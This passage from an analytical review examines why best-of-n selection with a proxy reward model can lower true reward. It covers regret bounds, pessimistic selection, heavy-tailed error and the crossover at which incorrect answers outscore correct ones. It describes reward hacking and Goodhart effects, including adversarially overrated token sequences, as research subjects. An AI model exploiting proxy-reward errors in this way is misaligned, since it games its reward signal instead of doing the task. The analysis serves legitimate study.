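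The part with M reflects a limit on what the labels can reveal. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given question, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

It remains to bound the best of about 2pM normal draws. Let Z be the largest amount by which any relevant compared answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For every t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those answers, where R is an answer's reward. Each term of the sum has the average e^(t²σ²/2), so

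E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and using the convexity of the exponential gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p = 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the data ceiling is 2.3σ, and best-of-n has enough KL to reach it at about n = 34. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the ceiling is 4.2σ, less than double, and n would have to be about 16,000 for best-of-n to have enough KL to reach it.

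The bound rises with K and then levels off without ever falling. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a case where the annotator compares every pair among √(2M) answers. For large K and M, the gain is then at least about σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. But the proxy in this construction is the exact expected reward given the labels. Its average over the selected answers equals their average gold reward, so optimizing it harder can't lower gold reward. The theory therefore explains why gains level off, but explaining a fall would require some further error in the proxy, which the model doesn't include.

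### Ten proxies and four formulas

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on the same pools of answers they used to compare best-of-n with tilting. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. Each fit used ten proxies of the same size, either 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

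The data clearly reject two of the four functions, √M and M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, R² was 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M, compared with 0.992 for √(log M). But log M reached 0.990, and a paired test found no significant difference between it and √(log M) (adjusted p = 1.000). When noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M), at 0.954 against 0.951. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noise delays the predicted pattern until M is larger, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M, with adjusted p-values below 0.05.

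The near-tie for the smallest proxy was to be expected, because log M and its square root are nearly linear in each other over this range. All three rivals bend less than √(log M), so a preference for √(log M) doesn't rule out a curve that bends more, such as a power law approaching a fixed ceiling. The gold scores give some reason to try one, because they were skewed towards low values for all four questions the researchers examined. Such scores usually have a thinner upper tail than the normal distribution, and the best score then grows more slowly with the number of draws than the theory assumes.

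This is a fitted curve, which puts it in the second grade of evidence. Both constants were free, and the fit used every value of M. The same proxies could have supported a forecast, but it would not have separated the two laws very clearly. If both laws pass through the results at M = 600 and M = 38,400, their predictions for M = 300,000 differ by only 7% of the earlier rise.

A larger difficulty is that the experiment lacks the structure the theorem assumes. Each training answer appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, winning that comparison would raise an answer's expected reward by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, and adding more such pairs could not increase that gain. The expected gain on newly generated answers to the test questions would be zero. Real proxies improve on new questions because similar answers tend to deserve similar scores, which independence rules out. Aouad and colleagues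 describe p as a stylized measure of how well preferences generalize across questions, but they don't measure it. The theorem suggested a shape for the curve but doesn't imply that this experiment would produce it.

Every question contributed 300 comparisons, so M also increased with the number of training questions, from two at M = 600 to 1,000 at M = 300,000. The curve could therefore reflect the number of questions as easily as the number of comparisons. Training one proxy on 30,000 comparisons from 100 questions and another on 30,000 from all 1,000 would separate the two effects, and the labels already exist.

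The results are in tension with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw almost no learning below a threshold of 2,000 comparisons, while the new law runs smoothly from 600 upward. The newer proxies started from much stronger pretrained models, which may explain the difference. No other experiment discussed here tests the law for M.

### The peak's position as a test

The position of the peak would test this theory better than its height, which many slowly rising functions can fit. Suppose gold reward starts to fall roughly where the data ceiling replaces the KL ceiling as the binding limit. The theorem does not include this assumption, but the assumption matches the advice of Aouad and colleagues to let K grow like log(pM). Best-of-n reaches a KL of log(1 + 2pM) when n is about 2.7 × (1 + 2pM), so for large pM the peak n\* should grow in proportion to M. If the attainable limit of log(p√(2M))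 applies instead, n\* should grow in proportion to √M.

On a plot of log n\* against log M, the slope should therefore be between ½ and 1. From M = 600 to M = 300,000, n\* would increase by a factor of between 22 and 500. If n\* barely changed, it would be hard to attribute the peak's position to a shortage of comparisons, although this would not refute the upper bound.

The measurements for this test exist in an appendix, which plots gold and proxy reward against n for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, with and without label noise. Aouad and colleagues neither list the positions of the peaks nor fit a trend to them. Peaks this flat would be hard to locate precisely with 128 questions, and n\* could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A shift of 22-fold or more should still be visible unless the later peaks lie beyond n = 8,192.

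## The explanation from reward-model error and coverage

Error in the proxy could explain why gold reward falls. The theory of preference data leaves this error out. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-n can fall short at each n when the proxy is imperfect.

### One cost that shrinks and one that grows

The theorem concerns a single question and uses three quantities. Regret is the average gold reward of some better comparison policy minus the average gold reward of best-of-n. The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over answers from the reference policy:

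ε² = E[(proxy − gold)²].

The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over answers sampled from the comparison policy. Suppose the comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If an answer sampled from the reference policy is correct with probability p, the restriction makes every correct answer 1/p times as probable, so C = 1/p. A question that the model solves once in ten attempts has C = 10.

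For rewards between 0 and R, and once n is large enough compared with C, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term is the reward lost by not having drawn a good enough answer. If we cap the comparison policy so that no answer is more than M times as probable as under the reference policy, we remove at most C/M of its probability. We can then imitate the capped policy with somewhat more than M draws from the reference policy, accepting each draw with a probability that reflects how strongly the capped policy favours it. Best-of-n picks the draw with the highest proxy score from the same set, so it does at least as well on the proxy as the imitation. The remaining loss comes from the removed C/M, which reduces the reward by at most R per unit of probability.

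The second term is the loss from selecting answers by the proxy reward instead of the true reward. Best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn, so it makes any answer at most n times as probable as in a single draw. The mean squared error over selected answers is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

With R = 1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the terms are:

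| n | Cost of missing good answers | Cost of trusting the proxy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.461 | 0.100 | 0.561 |
| 439 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.314 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| 8,192 | 0.006 | 0.905 | 0.911 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at n = (2RC·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which is 439 here. Apart from the logarithm, the best n scales as (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret bound at that n scales as (Cε²)^(1/3). If the proxy had a tenth of the error, the minimum would be at about n = 2,670.

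Best-of-n gets a better guarantee if the comparison policy makes no answer more than C∞ times as probable as the reference policy does. The first term then becomes R·e^(−n/C∞), and the best n is roughly C∞·log(R/ε), which changes little with the error ε. This guarantee applies to tasks marked right or wrong, because all correct answers have the same probability ratio and C∞ is also 1/p. For p = 0.1, cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the best n only from about 50 to about 75.

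### The lowest point of a bound is not the peak of a curve

Both bounds hold for a question with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, but one is lowest near n = 440 and the other near n = 50. The real peak can be near at most one of these values, and may be near neither.

Two proxies with this same error can produce different accuracy curves. The first gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.01, which ranks them perfectly, so accuracy keeps rising as n grows. The second is almost exact, but it gives the top score to some wrong answers that turn up once in 10,000 draws. Its accuracy is 0.9999^n − 0.8999^n, which peaks at n = 66.

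| | Best n | Regret at that n |
|---|---|---|
| Bound using C | 439 | 0.31 |
| Bound using C∞ | about 50 | 0.08 |
| Actual curve, first proxy | no peak | approaches 0 |
| Actual curve, second proxy | 66 | 0.008 |

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For each n, they construct a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of about ε√n. Because the problem can be different for each n, these bounds don't give the regret curve for any one problem. So the theory explains why gold reward can fall and limits how far, but it doesn't predict where a given curve will start to fall.

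Still, the bound suggests that reducing the proxy's error alone should move the peak to a larger n, which can be tested. The shift should follow a power law with an exponent near 2/3 when rewards are graded, but should be slight when answers are simply right or wrong. A different result would show that the bound is a poor guide to the peak, though it wouldn't contradict the theorem.

Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that rescaling the proxy changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. The bound therefore holds for every increasing rescaling that stays between 0 and R, and the natural choice for measuring ε is the one with the smallest error.

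### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that limits how much more probable any answer can become, however many samples it draws. Its target policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by (score − s)/β if the score is above a cut-off s, and by zero otherwise. The user chooses β, and s is then set so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximizes the average proxy score minus β times a penalty, the χ² divergence, which they define as (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient. The penalty therefore discourages high coverage coefficients, which let errors in the proxy score do more damage.

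In the divisor example from the beginning, β = 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.57, and four of the eight answers score above it. The top-scoring answer, which is wrong, gets a probability of 45%, whereas best-of-8 is certain to return it. The three correct answers share the other 55%.

In practice, the algorithm estimates s from n answers. It then goes through answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Once n is above roughly R/β, regret is at most a constant times

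ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

and n no longer appears. Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, or 0.032 in the numerical example. No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee much better, because for any C of at least 16 there are problems with a regret of ¼ε√C. As the proxy improves, this guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε, while the general guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3).

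The theorem sets a floor on the algorithm's performance for each β. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance can still decline as n grows if it starts above that floor. With β fixed, the algorithm also approaches one fixed policy as n grows, so its gold reward must eventually level off. This would happen whatever had caused best-of-n to decline, so a flat curve at large n is not evidence for this explanation.

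Soft best-of-n, with its weights of e^(λ·score), has a similar safeguard. For scores between 0 and R, it makes no answer more than e^(λR) times as probable, because even an answer with the highest possible score has its weight divided by the total weight of the pool. The loss from trusting the proxy is therefore at most ε·e^(λR/2) for any n, which is 0.12 when R = 1, λ = 5 and ε = 0.01. But the method also returns lower-scoring answers more often, which is purely a disadvantage if the proxy is good. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n and conclude that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

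### What the experiments on pessimism tested

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question with five language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, then drew subsamples of up to 8,192 answers. They scored the answers with four reward models, of which OASST was the smallest and ARMO-RM the largest. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. A smaller trial on 128 open-ended prompts was too noisy to separate the methods. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy at n = 8,192 relative to a single answer.

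| Model and task | Proxy | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ARMO-RM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The standard errors are below 2 points on GSM8K and between 6 and 11 on MATH. Pessimism prevented a real loss with the weak proxy, but with the strong proxy, best-of-n still performed well at 8,192 samples and was clearly ahead on GSM8K with Mistral-7B.

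The comparison is biased towards the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers picked the best β for each case but fixed n at its largest value. When they tuned n as well, the pessimistic algorithm and best-of-n performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, since the theory expects little difference when answers are simply right or wrong. If so, these tasks couldn't have revealed the advantage the theory predicts. The pessimistic algorithm's curves were nearly monotone, with a small dip at low β. The researchers attribute the dip to their fallback rule, which returned the best-of-n answer whenever the algorithm accepted nothing.

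These experiments demonstrate a method but don't test the theory. A test would compare the best n with the measured ε across proxies, and the researchers report no such comparison. They examine the errors most closely in a plot of proxy scores for one GSM8K question. With ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring answer in the pool was correct, so best-of-n would select a correct answer at large n. This result depends on the highest scores, and ε provides little information about them.

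### A different verdict under win rate

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They measure performance by the win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the gold reward. They measure the proxy's error by e, the probability that the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two fresh answers is better. A tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. Rescaling the scores doesn't change e.

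Since best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as probable, disagreements cost it at most about n·e in win rate. The cost of missing good answers is again the probability that the comparison policy loses to a cap, this time at n/log(1/e). Replacing that loss with its upper limit from C gives a regret of at most a constant times

log(1/e)·(n·e + C/n).

The minimum is at n = √(C/e), so the exponent is now ½ instead of 2/3. Sriraman and Block also prove that for any method that samples and scores, there are problems on which it can do no better than this kind of guarantee, up to the logarithm. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal. Even with the new metric, though, the bound does not predict where performance peaks. For the proxy that overrates a wrong answer once in 10,000 draws, e is 0.00011 and the formula gives n = 300, but the true peak is at 66.

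The two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose the gold reward is 0.2 for a median answer, 0.3 at the 90th percentile and 1 in the top 1%. One method always returns the answer at the 90th percentile. Another returns a top-1% answer 40% of the time and a median one otherwise.

| Method | Gold-judged win rate | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 0.30 |
| Gambling | 70% | 0.52 |

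The worst cases for best-of-n under average reward depend on this difference. They give large rewards to answers that the reference policy seldom produces, and such answers barely affect the win rate.

The two analyses use different metrics and also make different assumptions about the proxy. Sriraman and Block show that a small e can't guarantee a small loss of average reward. On tasks marked right or wrong, the win rate is ½ + (accuracy − p)/2, so the two metrics always agree. An experiment to show which analysis is more useful therefore needs graded rewards.

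Best-of-n can still decline at large n under win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block rank the n answers by proxy score and pick one at random from the top 1/M. As n grows, this approaches the policy that rewind-and-repeat samples from. The bound on its regret is the probability lost to a cap at M, plus M·e, plus 1/n, so the bound never gets worse with more samples. For the second proxy above, M = 10 gives 99.9% accuracy at large n, compared with best-of-n's peak of 99.2%.

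They also construct cases in which the win-rate regret of InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, is arbitrarily many times larger. The paper has no experiments, so we don't know how often such cases arise in practice. The pools that Huang and colleagues generated would allow a direct comparison on right-or-wrong tasks.

### How many times can the curve turn?

The claim by Khalaf and colleagues that gold reward has at most one turning point doesn't depend on ε or C. The earlier example with two bands of correct answers refutes the claim as stated, but it does hold under a stricter condition.

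Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at proxy rank u. A small increase in n moves probability from ranks below e^(−1/n) to ranks above it. Khalaf and colleagues multiply g by this change in probability. Since g is never negative, the product changes sign only once as u increases. They then apply a theorem that averaging a function over a family of distributions like this one can't create extra sign changes. But the theorem requires a fixed function, and the product changes with n. It changes sign at rank 0.61 for n = 2 and at rank 0.94 for n = 16.

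Suppose instead that g has a single peak: it rises up to some rank a and falls after it. Integration by parts gives the slope of the best-of-n curve as

∫₀¹ g′(u) · (−log u) · u^n du.

Only u^n now depends on n. Dividing the integral by a^n doesn't change its sign. After the division, ranks below a contribute a positive amount that shrinks as n grows, because (u/a)^n shrinks there, while ranks above a contribute a negative amount that grows in magnitude. The total can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so gold reward either rises and then falls or falls from the start. More generally, the curve can't have more turning points than g has.

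For a single question, two turning points in the curve would prove that gold reward isn't single-peaked in proxy rank. Single-peakedness is also easy to check directly by sorting answers by proxy score and averaging the gold reward within narrow bands. The curve can be calculated from g, so the empirical question is what shape g has for real proxies. Finite pools add small wiggles, so a turning point is convincing only if it appears in both halves of a randomly divided pool.

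Averages over questions can behave differently. In their toy example, Khalaf and colleagues take g(u) proportional to u^q(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. This function has one peak for any positive q. One question might have q = 1 and another q = 1,000.

| n | Gold reward, q = 1 | Gold reward, q = 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.005 | 0.336 |
| 38 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.680 | 0.342 |

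The average rises and falls twice, although each question's curve has a single peak. The number of peaks in an averaged curve therefore can't confirm or refute the condition.

In the first of two experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers used a reward model's scores as the gold reward and built the proxy by reversing the order of the top 5% to 20% of summaries. As n increased to 1,000, gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. Even with only 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. The decline resulted from the design, because the researchers put the error at the top of the ranking themselves.

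The second experiment used proxy errors that arose in training. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger gold model, with either no label noise or 25% label noise. They applied these proxies to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell. There, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak reward without the later decline. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which is the reference policy.

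Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the n or λ at which the slope of gold reward is zero. It needs gold scores for a sample of answers, so it calibrates to the peak rather than predicting it in advance. It also relies on the curve having only one turning point. On a curve like the average above, it could settle on the trough at n = 38.

Neither experiment tests the claim about turning points, because the first imposed the shape of g and the second reports one curve per proxy instead of one per prompt. But the second experiment's stored answers would provide 800 single-prompt curves for each proxy, all with gold scores.

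## The explanation from the tails of the reward scores

The average error is a poor guide to the highest-scoring answers, so another family of theories is based on the upper tail of the scores, meaning how quickly answers become rarer as the score rises.

### When the largest errors win

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the gold reward and an independent error. It calculates how the average gold reward of answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The results carry over to best-of-n because, given the second-highest of the n proxy rewards, the winner is a random answer whose proxy reward exceeds it.

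A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. The average gold reward of the selected answers returns to that of the reference policy if the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the gold reward's tail is lighter by a factor that grows faster than x. Average gold reward instead rises without limit if gold reward has no upper limit and the probability that the error exceeds x + 1, given that it exceeds x, goes to zero as x grows.

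If the error has a heavy tail, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error combined with an ordinary gold reward. Each further unit of error is much rarer than the last when the tail is very light, so a huge total then usually includes a high gold reward too.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a gold reward of 1, and wrong answers have a gold reward of 0. For three kinds of error in the proxy reward, the table shows the share of correct answers among those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x².

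| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

With the power-law error, accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and then falls back towards 50%, but never below it. An independent error can't push gold reward below its value at n = 1, whatever the error's tail, because an answer with a higher gold reward always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold. Huang and colleagues measured a drop below that value on GSM8K with the OASST proxy, so on at least some questions that proxy's errors must depend on whether the answer is correct.

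Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One such policy raises the combined probability of all answers scoring above t from q to c/t. This adds about c to the average score, and the KL divergence is at most (c/t)·log(1/q) nats. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. Best-of-n can't produce such a policy, because n alone determines how much it changes the probability of each rank.

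They then examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an optimizer to search for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that returned the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

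These are distributions of the proxy reward, but the theorem is about the error. A light-tailed proxy reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues think the fall probably comes from dependence between the error and the gold reward.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary answers, those within one unit of the average, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of gold reward at 0. I think it is 1, because selection still favours the best of the ordinary answers, but in either case stronger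 selection eventually stops raising gold reward. The result depends on which answers have the widest spread of errors, which is the subject of the next theory.

### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

Yano and colleagues consider problems whose answers are right or wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then n attempts contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer has a higher score than the highest-scoring incorrect one, so success depends on the maximum score in each group.

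The start of the curve depends on ordinary scores. Let A be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two attempts, best-of-n succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and wins the comparison, so

accuracy at n = 2 minus accuracy at n = 1 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

The second sample helps exactly when A is above ½. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports this probability, with ties counted as half, as the AUROC, a standard measure of a scorer's quality.

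The end of the curve depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. By a classical theorem, if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a distribution, that distribution is one of three types. Yano and colleagues use this theorem to work out whether the highest correct score or the highest incorrect score is larger as n grows. Combining the behavior at the start of the curve with the behavior at the end gives four patterns. The last column applies if the scores are normally distributed, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers and μw and σw for incorrect ones.

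| Correct answer wins a random pairing | Tail that wins at large n | Accuracy as n grows | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Correct | Rises | μc > μw and σc ≥ σw |
| More than half the time | Incorrect | Rises, then falls | μc > μw and σw > σc |
| Less than half the time | Correct | Falls, then rises | μc < μw and σc > σw |
| Less than half the time | Incorrect | Falls | μc < μw and σw ≥ σc |

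The curve's behavior at its two ends doesn't rule out extra turns in the middle. But if the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is quadratic in the score. The share of correct answers then has at most one peak or trough as the score rises, so the curve has at most one turning point.

The second row is the Gaussian condition for reward hacking, in which correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers vary more. A few incorrect answers then get extremely high scores, and a large enough sample includes them.

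### The crossover and its sensitivity

The largest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal,

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives the crossover, at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one:

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

The square of a ratio sits inside an exponential, so small changes in the spreads have enormous effects. With a mean gap of 1:

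| Spread gap σw − σc | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 260 samples |
| 0.25 | about 3,000 samples |
| 0.20 | about 270,000 samples |

If the true spreads are 1 and 1.2, and a researcher estimates them from 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers, the standard error of the gap is about 0.016. Shifting the estimated gap by one standard error in either direction moves the predicted crossover to about 50,000 or to more than 2 million.

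The crossover can be far from the accuracy peak. Take p = ½, means of 1 and 0, and spreads of 1 and 1.3, so that the crossover is at 260. Numerical integration gives these accuracies:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 260 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n accuracy | 50% | 61% | 68% | 71% | 64% | 51% |

The peak is near n = 16, about a sixteenth of the crossover. The formula also leaves out p. Yano and colleagues mention a correction that replaces n with np for correct answers and with n(1 − p) for incorrect ones. If p is 0.1 in this example, the corrected equation has no solution, because the approximate maximum is always higher for the incorrect answers. Accuracy still rises at first, because A is 0.73 for any p.

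When correct answers dominate the upper tail of the scores, accuracy approaches 1 slowly. On a single problem, the failure rate under a perfect verifier falls exponentially with n, but with normal scores and σc > σw, the failure rate of best-of-n falls roughly as n^(−(r² − 1)), where r = σc/σw, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of n. If r is 1.2, the failure rate falls roughly as n^(−0.44). This difference can be measured on a single problem, so it doesn't depend on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

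### Ten thousand answers to each problem

Yano and colleagues first tested their formulas on simulated scores drawn from normal distributions, with p between 0.05 and 0.5. All four patterns appeared where the conditions predicted, and the team reports that the crossover agreed well with the observed optimum. Because the simulations assumed normal scores, they check the algebra and the approximations but can't show that real reward models behave this way.

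The simulations aren't a very strict check of the approximations either. The simulated failure rates closely followed a formula with an exponent of 2(r − 1), but the derivation in an appendix, which doesn't use the extreme-value approximation, gives r² − 1. At r = 1.2 the two exponents are 0.40 and 0.44, which are hard to tell apart over a limited range of n. The gap is wider at r = 2, where they are 2 and 3.

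The real data came from Brown and colleagues, who released 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. The problems cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 41% of problems for correct answers and on 9% for incorrect ones. Distributions that allow skew fitted more often.

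Correct answers had the higher mean score in every listed combination of dataset and reward model, and incorrect answers usually had the larger variance. The scores were often skewed towards low values, so much of this extra variance, which by itself suggests widespread reward hacking, may come from very bad answers. For example, if a tenth of the incorrect answers break off halfway and receive very low scores, σw grows but the top of the ranking stays the same. On GSM8K, this Skywork model gave correct answers a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and incorrect answers a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. The formula gives a crossover near n = 125 for these values, even though both distributions had their longer tail on the low side.

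In 71% of the cases counted, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, so accuracy on those problems should eventually fall as n grows. Yet for the four reward models in one appendix table, average accuracy was still rising between n = 32 and n = 8,192. This doesn't contradict the theory, because on many problems the decline could begin only beyond n = 8,192, and gains on some problems can outweigh losses on others. But the condition is little help in predicting accuracy at the values of n people use.

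The last experiment tested a stopping rule. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. From the 32nd answer on, it stops sampling once the lower-mean component has the larger spread and the estimated crossover is no greater than the number of answers drawn.

| At a budget of 8,192 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
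|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without stopping | 39.5% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy with the rule | 39.4% | 35.0% |
| Samples saved | 28% | 32% |
| Accuracy without stopping, reward-hacking cases | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy with the rule, reward-hacking cases | 8.6% | 11.6% |

Accuracy climbs so slowly here that saving a quarter of the samples is easy. Based on interpolation between the reported budgets, a fixed budget with the same total number of samples would have scored about 39.2% with one reward model and 34.2% with the other. The rule's advantage over a fixed budget is therefore about 0.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. In the reward-hacking cases, the rule recovered less than half of what best-of-n had lost since n = 32.

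Any rule that sometimes stops early on problems where accuracy is falling would produce some of that recovery. Stopping the same number of runs at random points would show how much the estimated crossover adds. A more direct test of the theory would estimate the means and spreads for each problem from half of the 10,000 answers, predict the whole accuracy curve, and compare it with the curve from the other half. Yano and colleagues have the scores and labels for this test, but they checked the predicted peak on simulated data.

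### The tail of the proxy by itself

A third theory uses the tail of all the proxy scores together. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the probability of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score near the maximum. If κ is 5, 63% of answers score above 0.9, and if κ is 0.1, one in ten billion does. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean rare but enormous errors, so the two papers' results about heavy tails aren't interchangeable.

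Hsu and colleagues conclude from a bound on regret that a selection rule should be cautious when κ is large and aggressive when κ is small. Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the top √n scores and chooses a rule between soft best-of-n and the pessimistic selection of Huang and colleagues. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three generating models and four proxies, at up to 1,024 samples. They also tested it on open-ended prompts with a reward model as judge. Accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while accuracy under pessimistic selection levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimistic selection without the later decline. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples.

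The experiments support the method more than the explanation. Two proxies can have the same distribution of scores while one gives its top scores to correct answers and the other to incorrect ones, so κ can't determine whether best-of-n accuracy will decline as n grows. It could still be a useful warning sign if real proxies tend to fail on prompts where many answers score near the maximum. One could check this by sorting the prompts by κ and seeing whether accuracy peaks at a smaller n for those with high κ.

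In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) use only the upper tail of the proxy scores to forecast the average highest proxy score among N answers from a much smaller sample of m. They examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem and found that the bulk of the scores was irregular, while the upper tail looked like that of a normal distribution. Their method therefore takes only a top fraction of the m scores and finds the normal distribution whose upper tail has the same mean and variance. The forecast is that distribution's mean plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If the tail is normal, the error shrinks roughly as √(log N / m).

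This forecast contains no information about gold reward. In the divisor example, the answer with the best proxy score was wrong. All the theories of overoptimization predict that the highest proxy score rises with n, so even a perfect forecast of it wouldn't be evidence for one theory over another.

However, the same fit could repair a weakness in the test of tail competition. If applied separately to correct and incorrect answers, it would estimate the two spreads from high scores only, so terrible answers could no longer inflate σw. The crossover would still be hard to locate, because the expected maximum of standard normal draws rises only from 3.24 at n = 1,000 to 3.85 at n = 10,000. Over that range, a spread gap of 0.25 changes the difference between the two expected maxima by just 0.15.

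### Rescaling the scores

Applying an increasing function, such as the exponential, to every score doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns. But it does change the scores' means, variances and tail weight, so how can these explain the accuracy curve?

The objection is serious for the Gaussian condition. In the earlier example, correct scores had mean 1 and spread 1, and incorrect scores had mean 0 and spread 1.3. We can take the exponential of every score in that example.

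| | Original scores | Exponentials of the scores |
|---|---|---|
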